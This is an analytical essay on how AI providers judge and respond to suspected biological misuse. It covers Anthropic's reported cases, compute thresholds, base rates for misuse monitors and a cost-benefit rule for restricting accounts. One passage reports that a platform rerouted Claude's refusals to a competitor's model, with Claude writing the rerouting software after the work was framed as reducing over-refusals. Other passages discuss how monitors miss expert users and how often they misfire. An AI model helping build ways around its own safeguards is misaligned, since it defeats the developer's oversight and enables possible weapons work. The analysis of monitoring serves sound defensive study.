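1. If a model can help someone cause mass harm, releasing it without strong safeguards could lead to enormous and irreversible damage.
2. There is specific evidence that this model may have that ability.
3. More testing will not settle the question before people start using the model.
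4. The safeguards cost far less than the harm they might prevent, and the developer can remove them later.

The developer should therefore treat the threshold as crossed until it has evidence to rule this out.

People disagree about how likely a successful biological attack is, though few dispute that one could be catastrophic. Anthropic describes AI-assisted attacks as low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledges that its own staff debate the size of the risk. Without the second premise, the argument would apply to every program ever written. Nobody can strictly prove that a spreadsheet will never help a weapon-maker, but there is no particular reason to suspect that one will. The third premise is true only if the developer has already decided to release the model on schedule. Hong's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February. Waiting that long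 would be a long delay for a commercial product, but a possible one.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Its first half depends on who bears the burden of the restriction, which may fall mostly on scientists like the virologist. A serious objection to its second half is that no evidence could ever lift the restriction. If a trial finds uplift, the developer keeps the safeguards, and if it finds none, a cautious reviewer can always answer that the trial was too small, its participants too unskilled or its model out of date. Ruling out danger also gets harder over time, since each new model is likely to be more capable than the last. The objection has some support, because Anthropic's restrictions have grown since 2025 from the narrow range of information blocked in Opus 4 to the wide range of dual-use questions restricted in Fable 5.

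One reply is that ruling something out does not require absolute proof. A developer can decide before a trial which result would be good enough, as Gupta and colleagues did, and the biological plans passed under their criteria. The radiological case supports this reply less than it may seem to, because the retest cleared a model that Amazon had altered to make it safer. That result justified releasing the altered model but not removing the alterations. Choosing criteria also takes judgment, and a developer could choose ones that favor the answer it wants. Publishing the criteria in advance makes this harder, and would also have helped with GPT-5, where outsiders cannot tell whether the reported change followed new evidence or commercial pressure.

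Another reply is that a model adds less risk once equally capable models are freely available, even if the model itself has not changed. Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, tested this marginal risk by comparing the help that novices got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small, with no laboratory work and no statistically significant result. Such comparisons give developers a way to lift a restriction, but if every developer relied on them, each could cite the last release to justify its own, and the total risk could keep growing without any company adding much to it.

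Developers can also narrow a restriction without lifting it. Anthropic's system for Opus 4 allowed vetted organizations to get exemptions from some of the classifiers, which reduces the harm of being wrong about the threshold. The argument for restricting a model until its developer can rule out the danger is reasonable when there are strong warning signs, provided the developer states in advance what would change its mind and limits the burden on legitimate scientists. Without those conditions, the restriction may become permanent.

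### The view from a cloud provider

Companies that rent out computers have even less information. A cloud provider might learn, while arranging a contract, that a customer is training a model on biological data. The provider would know how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but it could not see the data or tell what the model is for or what it can do once trained. The model might predict which patients will respond to a cancer drug or which mutations make a virus more dangerous.

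Governments have tried to treat the amount of computation used in training as a warning sign. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the US government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order did not ban training above either threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

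A cloud provider can estimate this number without reading anything the customer stores. Suppose the customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and keeps them working at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so they would pass the biological threshold in about three days and the general one in almost eight years. The provider can therefore be fairly confident that a customer who rented ten chips for an afternoon did not train a very large model on them. It is less sure about the customer's total, because the customer may also use other providers or its own machines.

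The amount of computation used to train a model cannot establish that the model is dangerous. Two customers could use the same amount, one to train a model on human viruses and the other to train one on crop plants. A small model can also be better than a large one at a particular job. NTI reports that tools built for one purpose still outperform large general biological models on specific tasks, and that private datasets are becoming an important source of ability. A low threshold would therefore catch many harmless projects, while a high one could miss a small, specialized and dangerous model. The amount of training computation also does not reflect what people do with a model afterward, such as connecting it to an agent.

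A compute threshold is useful mainly for deciding which customers to ask for more information. The cloud provider could ask what data the customer is using, whether the customer has removed dangerous viruses' sequences from that data, and who will have access to the finished model. The provider would probably learn the most from the customer's own safety tests, if the customer has run any and will share them.

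## What did Anthropic do about scientists whose purpose it could not establish?

In September 2026, Anthropic described five real cases, one of them much like the invented virologist's, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own service before. Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts, although it never established what any of the research was ultimately for and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

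All of the users had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude in certain countries, and Anthropic says they also tried to obscure the purpose of their research. None of them used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The company withheld the names of institutions and countries, as well as specific agents and techniques.

### Chikungunya

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Such research alters an organism's genes to create or enhance some property. The applicants wanted to study how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Vaccine developers could use the results, but so could someone who wanted a more harmful virus. Chikungunya also circulates naturally, so investigators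 would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.

The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the application seemed to describe civilian scientists, yet the work was to take place at a military research institute. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein added that a military institution doing gain-of-function research was still concerning.

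Anthropic connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers treated Claude's refusals as a defect and arranged for sensitive questions to go to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the later software for this rerouting, because the developers had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Gounder (2026) points out in the newsletter article *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say which company's model took over or whether it answered. Anthropic also did not say which version of Claude had received the original request.

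Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised users' locations, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Anthropic then found that Claude had been helping edit materials from the same chikungunya project, and inferred that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The new materials emphasized functions the altered virus had lost, whereas the grant application had focused on functions gained. The scientists may have been disguising their work or reporting what they found. Common Dreams, reprinting an NBC News report, said Anthropic had blocked all the researchers' attempts, which was true of the grant application but not of the later editing.

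### Avian influenza

The case most like the invented virologist's came to light the same month. A researcher in a country Anthropic does not serve had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using a private email service and an automatically generated username. The research was about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and why it can cause severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. Related viruses have killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person.

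Anthropic knew more about this researcher than the virologist's provider knows about her. The work had a credible institutional setting, and the labels on the data suggested that the group probably had the viruses in its laboratory. Anthropic concluded from the details of the plan that the research was at a very early stage but involved a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It worried about a laboratory accident as well as deliberate misuse. It had a fairly good idea of the possible consequences but could not establish the researcher's intent.

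Anthropic also considered the uplift limited. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which belong to its weakest class of models. Classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked the work, and Anthropic counts it as a success that they limited the researcher to weaker help. That is reasonable, but Anthropic also describes the help as primarily clerical while listing study design among the tasks, and many scientists would not call that clerical. The estimate of uplift rests partly on Anthropic's general view that these two models cannot do expert-level biology.

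Anthropic had given Sonnet 4 weaker protections than Opus 4 based on a threshold that concerned people with basic technical training, not experts. An expert then spent weeks using Sonnet 4 for research that the better-protected models would have refused to discuss. The decision may still have been correct, since a weak model probably adds little to what an expert can do.

### Orthopoxviruses

Someone used another account to produce a grant application for a state-associated infectious disease laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The applicants wanted to understand how these viruses disable part of the body's defenses, and proposed to show that a virus without this ability causes less disease. Anthropic thought the knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve the ability, strengthen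 it or transfer it to another virus.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and contingency plans. The classifier did not block any of it, which Anthropic attributes to the research being dual-use and explicitly focused on weakening the virus.

The account belonged to a reseller, whose customers together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. Anthropic could therefore say much more about the laboratory described in the application than about the person typing. It does not say whether anyone submitted the application or whether the experiments took place.

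The bird flu project sounds more alarming, but Claude gave the orthopoxvirus researcher much more substantial help. A reviewer who ranked accounts by what Claude contributed, rather than by topic, might therefore start with the orthopoxvirus researcher. But drafting an application is much less than doing the experiments, and a laboratory with high-containment facilities presumably employs people who can write one, so Claude may have saved them several weeks without enabling anything they could not have done.

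### Venoms and toxins

The last two cases involved substances that cannot spread from person to person. Many such substances have both medical and hostile uses. For example, several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraines.

In one of these cases, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of peptides (small proteins) from the venoms of many animals, and then a program to generate improved versions. The stated goal was to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis, and some of the underlying toxins are subject to export controls coordinated by the Australia Group, an association of countries that tries to keep its members' exports from contributing to chemical and biological weapons. The researcher belonged to a state-supported program, and international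 assessments had raised concerns about work on this class of toxins in the program's country, including the use of AI for weapons.

In the other case, a researcher used Claude to redesign various toxins for a national research program. The work also covered a protein from a hemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a priority threat. Again, the stated aims were mostly medical. But when Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and the viral proteins vague, and Anthropic could not tell why.

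Anthropic does not name the models in either case. The classifier allowed most of the work, and Anthropic says this was by design. It built the classifier to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were experts working on new compounds, which the classifier was not built to block. Anthropic could have widened it to cover toxin design in general, but the wider classifier would have blocked a great deal of ordinary drug development.

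Anthropic's broadest conclusion from this was that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programs for trusted users. A drug developer and a poison developer who need the same molecule may send identical messages. The provider can then treat them differently only by using information from outside the messages, such as proof of the customer's identity, evidence about the institution, and a record of the customer's activity over time. Anthropic therefore wants to verify users and retain some of their data.

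In the five cases, a classifier designed for novices let experts through, but nobody had been vetted, so the cases provide no evidence about how well vetting works. If the venom researcher had applied for trusted access and answered every question truthfully, the reviewer would have found a working scientist with a plausible medical project and state support. The reviewer would still have had to decide whether that state's support was a reason to refuse. Vetting would probably have excluded most of these researchers because of where they worked, as the existing regional rules already did on paper.

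In its closing summary, Anthropic makes a more modest proposal to filter the most dangerous content and capabilities and let legitimate users past the filters through trusted access programs. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks and a former US assistant secretary of defense, also told the New York Times that only trusted researchers should have AI tools capable of this level of biology.

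### Banning someone for a different reason

Anthropic banned both the venom and toxin accounts for violating its Supported Regions Policy, so it only had to show that the researchers were using Claude from a region where its use was not allowed.

The regional rule is attractive to a company that cannot resolve the harder questions. The company can apply it without a virologist and before a long investigation ends. It also doesn't have to accuse anyone of making a weapon, which matters if the scientist really is looking for a painkiller. Because the rule covers everyone in the region, a scientist cannot reasonably complain that the company made it up after reading the research.

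But these accounts attracted so much attention because of suspicion about the biology, not because of the regional rule. Anthropic could have banned a student in the same country under that rule for using Claude to write an essay. In these cases, the rule gave Anthropic a justification it could prove. American prosecutors did something similar when they convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion, but they had few doubts about his other crimes, whereas Anthropic had serious doubts about whether these scientists had done anything else wrong.

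Weber argues that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons and that the United States should therefore deny their researchers these models. If he is right about those programs, a scientist's country affects the probability that the work is dangerous. But country is still a very broad criterion, because it excludes every cancer researcher there along with the weapons researchers.

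Anthropic also cannot use the regional rule against a customer who has not broken it. Suppose the virologist lives in a country where Claude is available, has one account in her own name and pays with her own card. If she sent the same messages as the bird flu researcher, Anthropic would have to either let her continue or restrict her because of the work itself, without being able to prove that the work crossed the hazard threshold. All five published cases involved evasion of the regional controls, so they don't show what Anthropic does with a customer like her.

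A rule about location may even make that decision easier to postpone. When Anthropic bans someone for their location, it does not have to decide whether their experiments would otherwise have been acceptable. The venom researcher learned that Claude was unavailable to them, but not whether a colleague in a permitted country could use it for the same work. Other scientists learn very little from such a ban about which biology work Anthropic allows.

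### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and counted about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had what the company called "notable dual-use potential". As Gounder notes, the company did not identify the projects or say how many had that potential. If "most" means more than half, the number could be from two or three to about 17.

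Some readers of the news will have come away with a different impression. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, gave the figure as about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" and left out the ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's wording may have contributed, because the sentence just before the figure describes the five cases as examples of "potentially concerning activity" on its platform, and the two sentences are easy to conflate.

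The sweep also has no comparison group. Anthropic does not say how many research efforts with dual-use potential it would find in a month of activity from American or European institutions. There would surely be some, since laboratories everywhere study dangerous viruses and toxins. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the institutions in the sweep were doing an unusual amount of risky work.

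Other coverage overstated the evidence about the five cases themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had expressly avoided claiming. Several headlines said Anthropic had blocked possible weapons work. It did eventually ban the accounts, but its classifier had let the orthopoxvirus application through and had barely hindered the venom and toxin research. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) had a similar headline, but the article made clear that Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers intended harm.

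### Can anyone check the report?

Two experts who read the report before publication found it alarming. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said they were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both statements, which appear in Volz's article, assume that the scientists were developing weapons, a question Anthropic left open.

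Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that it was impossible to determine how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons program. The viruses in the report already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the US military also funds research on infections that could threaten its troops. Koblentz accepted that getting around access controls could indicate secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons program, but said it could also mean that ambitious scientists wanted the best tools. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the help their American and European colleagues already had.

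Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better. He also said that before judging whether research belonged to a weapons program, he would want to know the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, who funded the work, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active program. Anthropic may know some of this, but readers cannot look it up without names or countries.

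Some critics therefore doubt the whole account. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, an article by Combs in The National, quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. It also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to advertise how powerful their models are. Anthropic does have a stake in the subject. Its report presents its classifiers as robust in the areas they were built for, and recommends a kind of access program that AI companies would run.

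Anthropic still has a good reason for withholding the names. It does not accuse these working scientists of intending harm, and it fears that identifying them or their laboratories could put them in danger. If it had named an innocent toxin researcher in a document about biological weapons, it could not easily have repaired the damage. The scientists' safety does not explain as well why Anthropic also withheld some of the agents and techniques, but publishing those might have given someone else useful ideas.

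The critics' complaint applies more strongly to some claims than to others. Anthropic had little motive to invent its admission that it could not establish the scientists' purpose, because the admission weakens its account. The estimate that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help from Claude is more convenient for the company, and outsiders would need the messages to assess it. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build its classifier or publish the cases. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for doing so but regretted that such efforts were voluntary. Anthropic chose to describe these five cases, and outsiders cannot tell how it selected them from whatever else it found.

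Independent specialists could examine the records in confidence and publish their conclusions without naming anyone. Weber and Monarez came closest to doing this, but the New York Times describes them as reviewing the report, not the accounts behind it.

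## How much evidence justifies which response?

If the hypothetical virologist has broken no regional rule, her provider has to weigh the chance that she is dangerous against the harm of being wrong about her. Asking who she is would harm her much less than closing her account. The chance that she is dangerous depends first on the base rate, the share of all customers who are dangerous.

### Why most flags are false alarms

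Suppose 1,000,000 people use a provider's models for biology and 10 of them are dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then flags 9 dangerous users and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 0.09% of the people it flags are dangerous.

People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee misconduct by AI models, corrects for it by assuming that 8% of cases are malicious. If 8% of biology users were dangerous, 89% of the users flagged by the classifier in the example would be dangerous, even though its accuracy on each kind of user would be unchanged. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so F1, a common summary score, is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use.

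*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs that try to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector would score a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time, but when 2% of the cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It also flagged 38.7% of the harmless cases that were hard to tell from attacks, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless ones. A virologist's legitimate work is similarly hard to tell from dangerous use, so a false positive rate of 1% across all biology users could be far higher among virologists.

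The provider could make the classifier stricter about what it flags, but it would then miss more dangerous users, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out. If a stricter setting wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate users but caught 60% of dangerous ones, about 0.6% of the flagged users would be dangerous. That is nearly seven times the share under the looser setting, but four of the ten dangerous users would not be flagged for review.

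A second review of the flagged accounts helps more. Suppose it keeps 90% of the dangerous users and 2% of the legitimate ones. About 8 dangerous users and 200 legitimate ones remain, so the chance that a remaining user is dangerous rises to only 3.9%, even after two fairly good filters. The true chance might well be lower, because the calculation assumes that the reviewer and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. Whatever led the classifier to flag a virologist's messages may also alarm a human reviewer.

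### A real search

Anthropic had to run such a search on its own contractors. It disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people hired through outside vendors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

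Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, gives the same result for the 62.

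Anthropic could explain about 95% of the flags from its records of who sent the messages and what their jobs were. Providers seldom have such records about their customers. If the virologist's messages had turned up in this search, Anthropic could have checked whether someone had assigned her to ask those questions.

Attributing flagged transcripts to red-teaming also doesn't rule out genuine attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have served the purpose. Staff read only 30 of the roughly 378 flagged transcripts attributed to red-teaming, chosen at random. If five of the 378 had been genuine attempts, a sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

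The search provides little information about the base rate either. If one contractor in 100,000 were dangerous, as in the invented example, a group of 50,000 would contain nobody dangerous about 61% of the time. A clean result would therefore be expected both at that base rate and at a true rate of zero.

### A rule for acting

At 3.9%, the virologist is probably innocent, but that does not settle what the provider should do. People buy fire insurance although their houses will probably not burn down. The provider needs to compare what a response would prevent if she is dangerous with what it would cost if she is not. Five quantities matter:

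- *p* is the probability that the customer intends harm.
- *q* is the probability that the model's help crosses the hazard threshold.
- *H* is the harm to expect if both are true, after allowing for the chance that the attack fails anyway.
- *r* is the share of that harm that the response prevents.
- *C* is the cost of the response to a legitimate user.

If the provider does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × *q* × *H*. A response prevents a share *r* of it. The customer is legitimate with probability 1 − *p*, and in that case the response costs *C*. The provider should therefore act when

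*p* × *q* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The difference between the two sides is the net benefit of the response. If several responses pass the test, the provider should choose the one with the largest net benefit, which may not be the most severe.

The rule leaves out accidents by honest scientists, which worried Anthropic in the bird flu case. The provider can add these accidents as another source of harm. They may matter even if they are rare, because nearly all the flagged users are honest.

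This example uses *p* = 3.9% and *H* = 100,000 to compare three responses: asking for verification, restricting access to some of the model's abilities, and banning the account. All the numbers in the table below are invented, and they only need to share a unit. If *C* is in hours of a scientist's time, for example, the scientist loses two hours to verification and five working weeks to a ban.

| Response | *r* | *C* | Net benefit if *q* = 1% | Net benefit if *q* = 10% |
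|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for verification | 0.3 | 2 | 9.8 | 115.1 |
| Restrict access | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 | 175.8 |
| Ban | 0.6 | 200 | −168.8 | 41.8 |

If *q* is 1%, verification does best, restriction barely passes and a ban does far more harm than good. If *q* is 10%, all three pass and restriction does best. The evidence about the virologist's intent is the same in both columns, so the provider's response depends on whether the help she got was dangerous enough, which it cannot verify.

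With the same numbers, the provider should do nothing when *q* is below about 0.16%. Verification is best from there to about 2.2%, restriction from 2.2% to about 44%, and a ban above that. A ban passes the test at about 8%, but restriction remains the better choice up to 44% because a ban prevents only a little more harm and burdens a legitimate user ten times as much.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, similarly proposes cheaper responses for weaker evidence. It suggests that a provider might be able to afford human review of only the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, but could refuse the most suspicious 2% or pass them to a weaker model.

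### Evidence from many messages

A provider can judge a customer on more than one message, so a poor detector can be good enough if an attacker has to get past it many times. Redwood Research considers a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and catches only 5% of a skilled attacker's requests. If the attacker needs 100 requests, the monitor has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one.

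The same arithmetic makes false alarms likely for legitimate users who write a lot. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if a monitor flags a safe sequence at any step, and a long sequence has many steps. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, a harmless user has about a 10% chance of at least one flag after 100 messages, 39% after 500, and 95% after 3,000. The virologist sent several hundred messages and the bird flu researcher sent thousands. If any single flag opened an investigation, almost every scientist who relied on the model would eventually be investigated.

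The provider should therefore consider both how many flags a customer has had and how many messages they have sent. At Redwood Research's rates, an attacker who sends only dangerous requests would average about five flags per 100 messages, and a harmless user 0.1. One flag in 100 messages would lower the odds that the user is an attacker to about a third of what they were, because an attacker would probably have had more. Two flags would multiply the odds by about 18, and three by about 950.

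These figures are too optimistic because they count every message as an independent test. If a classifier mistakes one of the virologist's questions about animal experiments for something worse, it will probably make the same mistake about the next twenty, so twenty such flags are not much more informative than one. Attackers can also benefit, since someone who finds a wording that the classifier misses can keep using it. Redwood Research proposes combining several different monitors to make this harder.

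Accumulation also helps only if the attacker needs many messages. At a detection rate of 5%, the monitor would have a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten requests. Redwood Research assumed that a biological attack would take at least hundreds of requests, but acknowledged that a few very good answers might be enough and that this could be a point of real disagreement. Anthropic made a similar assumption when it judged that the contractor chats had probably not raised the risk, partly because most were short. The blogger Zvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker might be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single exchange could make a large difference.

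Evidence about some customers should also change a provider's estimate for the rest. An attacker who makes 100 requests has about a 0.6% chance of escaping Redwood Research's monitor, so if 200 people each tried this, one would probably get through. Under the proposal, a provider with more than three investigations into attempted weapons work open at once should either shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable. A provider that confirmed 30 cases in a month would likewise have to raise the invented base rate of 10 in a million.

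### When is it worth finding out more?

More information is useful to the provider only if it could change the response. If the virologist's provider is confident that *q* is between 5% and 40%, a more exact estimate wouldn't change its response, because restriction is the better choice throughout that range given the numbers above.

Suppose instead that the provider thinks *q* is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. If it has to act now, restriction has the highest expected net benefit, at 88.0. If a panel of virologists could first tell it which figure was right, the expected net benefit would rise to 92.8, because the provider would switch to verification if the answer was 1%. The panel's answer is therefore worth 4.8. Knowing for certain whether the customer meant harm would be worth about 41, since the provider could then ban only the dangerous customers and leave every honest one alone.

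Learning the value of *q* is worth little, even though *q* changes the best response, because restriction is a reasonable choice at both values. The provider therefore does not lose much by guessing. The answer would be worth far more to a provider that could only ban an account or leave it alone. Responses of intermediate severity make a provider less dependent on facts it cannot establish.

Waiting for the panel can also allow more harm. If a one-week delay let through a tenth of the harm that restriction would have prevented, it would add about 11 units of harm, more than twice the value of the panel's answer. The provider would then do better to restrict the account first and consult the panel afterward. Redwood Research similarly suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for human review.

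Leaving the account fully open while waiting for more information makes sense if that information is easy to get, will arrive soon and could clear the customer. It also makes sense early on, when the customer has had only general help and a few more days of access would add little. The virologist's first week of paper summaries probably counts as general help of this kind, but her requests to plan animal experiments may not.

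### Does looking innocent count against someone?

Looking innocent is evidence that a customer is dangerous only if dangerous users look innocent more often than legitimate users do. Even if capable attackers hide their intent, as Anthropic argues, that alone does not justify extra suspicion of customers who look innocent.

Looking innocent can slightly reduce suspicion of a user, but it can hardly increase it when almost every legitimate user looks innocent. Suppose 99% of legitimate users look innocent, as do 8 of the 10 dangerous users in the example. Among users who look innocent, the share who are dangerous is then 0.81 in 100,000, down from 1 in 100,000 among all users. If all 10 dangerous users looked innocent, the share would be 1.01 in 100,000, almost the same as among all users.

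The kind of danger that remains does change. If the two dangerous users who were detected were amateurs, the dangerous users still hidden are more capable and could do more harm. If an amateur would cause a tenth as much harm as an expert, the expected harm from a user who looks innocent is almost exactly the same as the expected harm from an average user before the provider had looked at anyone. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to relax when messages look harmless, but it does not justify treating harmless messages as a warning.

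If alarming messages raise the probability that someone is dangerous, their absence must lower it, at least slightly. A reviewer who treats alarming messages as a sign of malice and harmless ones as a sign of cunning is no longer using the messages as evidence, because nothing a customer writes could lower the reviewer's suspicion.

Anthropic's own cases do not depend on this mistake, because the company claims that the warning signs appear when reviewers put the interactions in context. Context may well distinguish dangerous users from others, but the provider has to compare each customer with legitimate users in the same position. Every scientist who uses Claude from an unsupported country must get around the regional controls, whether they work on cancer or on weapons. Among those scientists, a disguised location is no evidence of a hidden weapons program, although it would be somewhat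 suspicious in a customer who had no need to disguise it. The request to keep the toxins vague in a progress report is better evidence if scientists on harmless projects seldom ask for that, but nobody has published how often they do.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

One objection to the rule is that nobody knows *q* or *H*, so a provider could reach any conclusion by choosing suitable numbers. The published estimates are very uncertain. According to Zvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop an unprecedented biological weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these ranges gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group, a 400-fold difference. Zvi considers several of the figures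 too low, especially for accidental release.

One reply is that the provider cannot avoid guessing. If it takes no action on the virologist's account because *q* is unknown, it is acting as though *q* were below 0.16%, given the other numbers in the example. Writing the guess down at least lets others dispute it. The provider also doesn't need an exact figure. Another virologist who could not say whether *q* was 4% or 20% might still be confident that it was above 2.2%, which would be enough to choose restriction over verification.

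Another answer comes from research on decisions under deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes recommend looking for a strategy that does reasonably well across many plausible futures, rather than the best one for a single forecast, and adjusting it as people learn more.

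This can be applied to the table by working out how far each response could fall short of the best one. If *q* could be either 1% or 10%, restriction could fall short by up to 9.5, verification by up to 61, and a ban by up to 179. Restriction is therefore the safest choice for a provider that has no idea which value is right. It is still the safest if *H* might also be ten times smaller, though it could then fall short by about 17. The result depends on the invented costs and would change if restriction were much more of a burden than the table assumes.

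Neither reply fully answers the objection. When an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 400, the plausible range can easily include both values at which the provider should do nothing and values at which it should ban the account. The provider can then use the rule to identify which disagreement matters, but not to resolve it.

### Could a large enough harm justify anything?

The other objection is that *H* can overwhelm everything else. In the example, *H* is small. If a unit is an hour of a scientist's time, worth $100, *H* is $10 million. In a passage Zvi quotes, Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, so the event itself would cost tens of trillions. An *H* of $10 million therefore corresponds to at most a one-in-a-million chance that the attacker causes such a pandemic.

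Someone could reasonably choose a value of *H* a thousand times larger. Even if *q* were only 1%, a ban would then pass the test for all 10,000 flagged users before anyone had reviewed them, and verification would pass for all one million biology users. If *H* were another hundred times larger, the provider could justify banning all one million because of ten people, so the rule is probably flawed.

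Critics have raised similar worries about the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is fairly modest because the measures must be cost-effective. Stronger versions require precautions against any possible catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that these versions forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks.

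His point applies to biology. Some of the people a provider might ban are working on vaccines or looking for early signs of an outbreak, so banning them could also contribute to a catastrophe. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel turns this problem into a test of consistency. A version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also give grounds for rejecting it.

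Suppose that banning a legitimate user has a small chance, *s*, of allowing an equally bad epidemic that their work would have helped to prevent. *H* then appears on both sides of the rule, and a larger *H* no longer automatically favors a ban. For a user with *p* = 3.9% and *q* = 1%, no value of *H* can justify a ban if *s* is more than about 1 in 4,100. For an average biology user, the limit is about 1 in 17 million. So if the million users together had more than about a 6% chance of preventing such an epidemic, banning all of them would do more harm than good, however bad the epidemic. A single virologist's *s* is probably well below 1 in 4,100, so a very large *H* could still justify banning one who remained under suspicion after a review.

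The principle can also be limited by restricting when it applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only if the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, would lose little by forgoing the other options' possible gains, and faces unacceptable outcomes under those options. The threats must also be realistic. Asking the virologist for verification could meet these conditions because an honest scientist loses only a couple of hours, but banning her does not, because she might lose her project.

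The size of *H* also matters less than it seems to when the provider is choosing between responses. A larger *H* favors whichever response prevents the most harm, which may not be the most severe one. In the table, a ban prevents 60% of the harm and restriction prevents 50%. But if banned users often opened new accounts or moved to a rival's model, a ban might prevent no more harm than restriction, and would then be the worse choice at any value of *H*.

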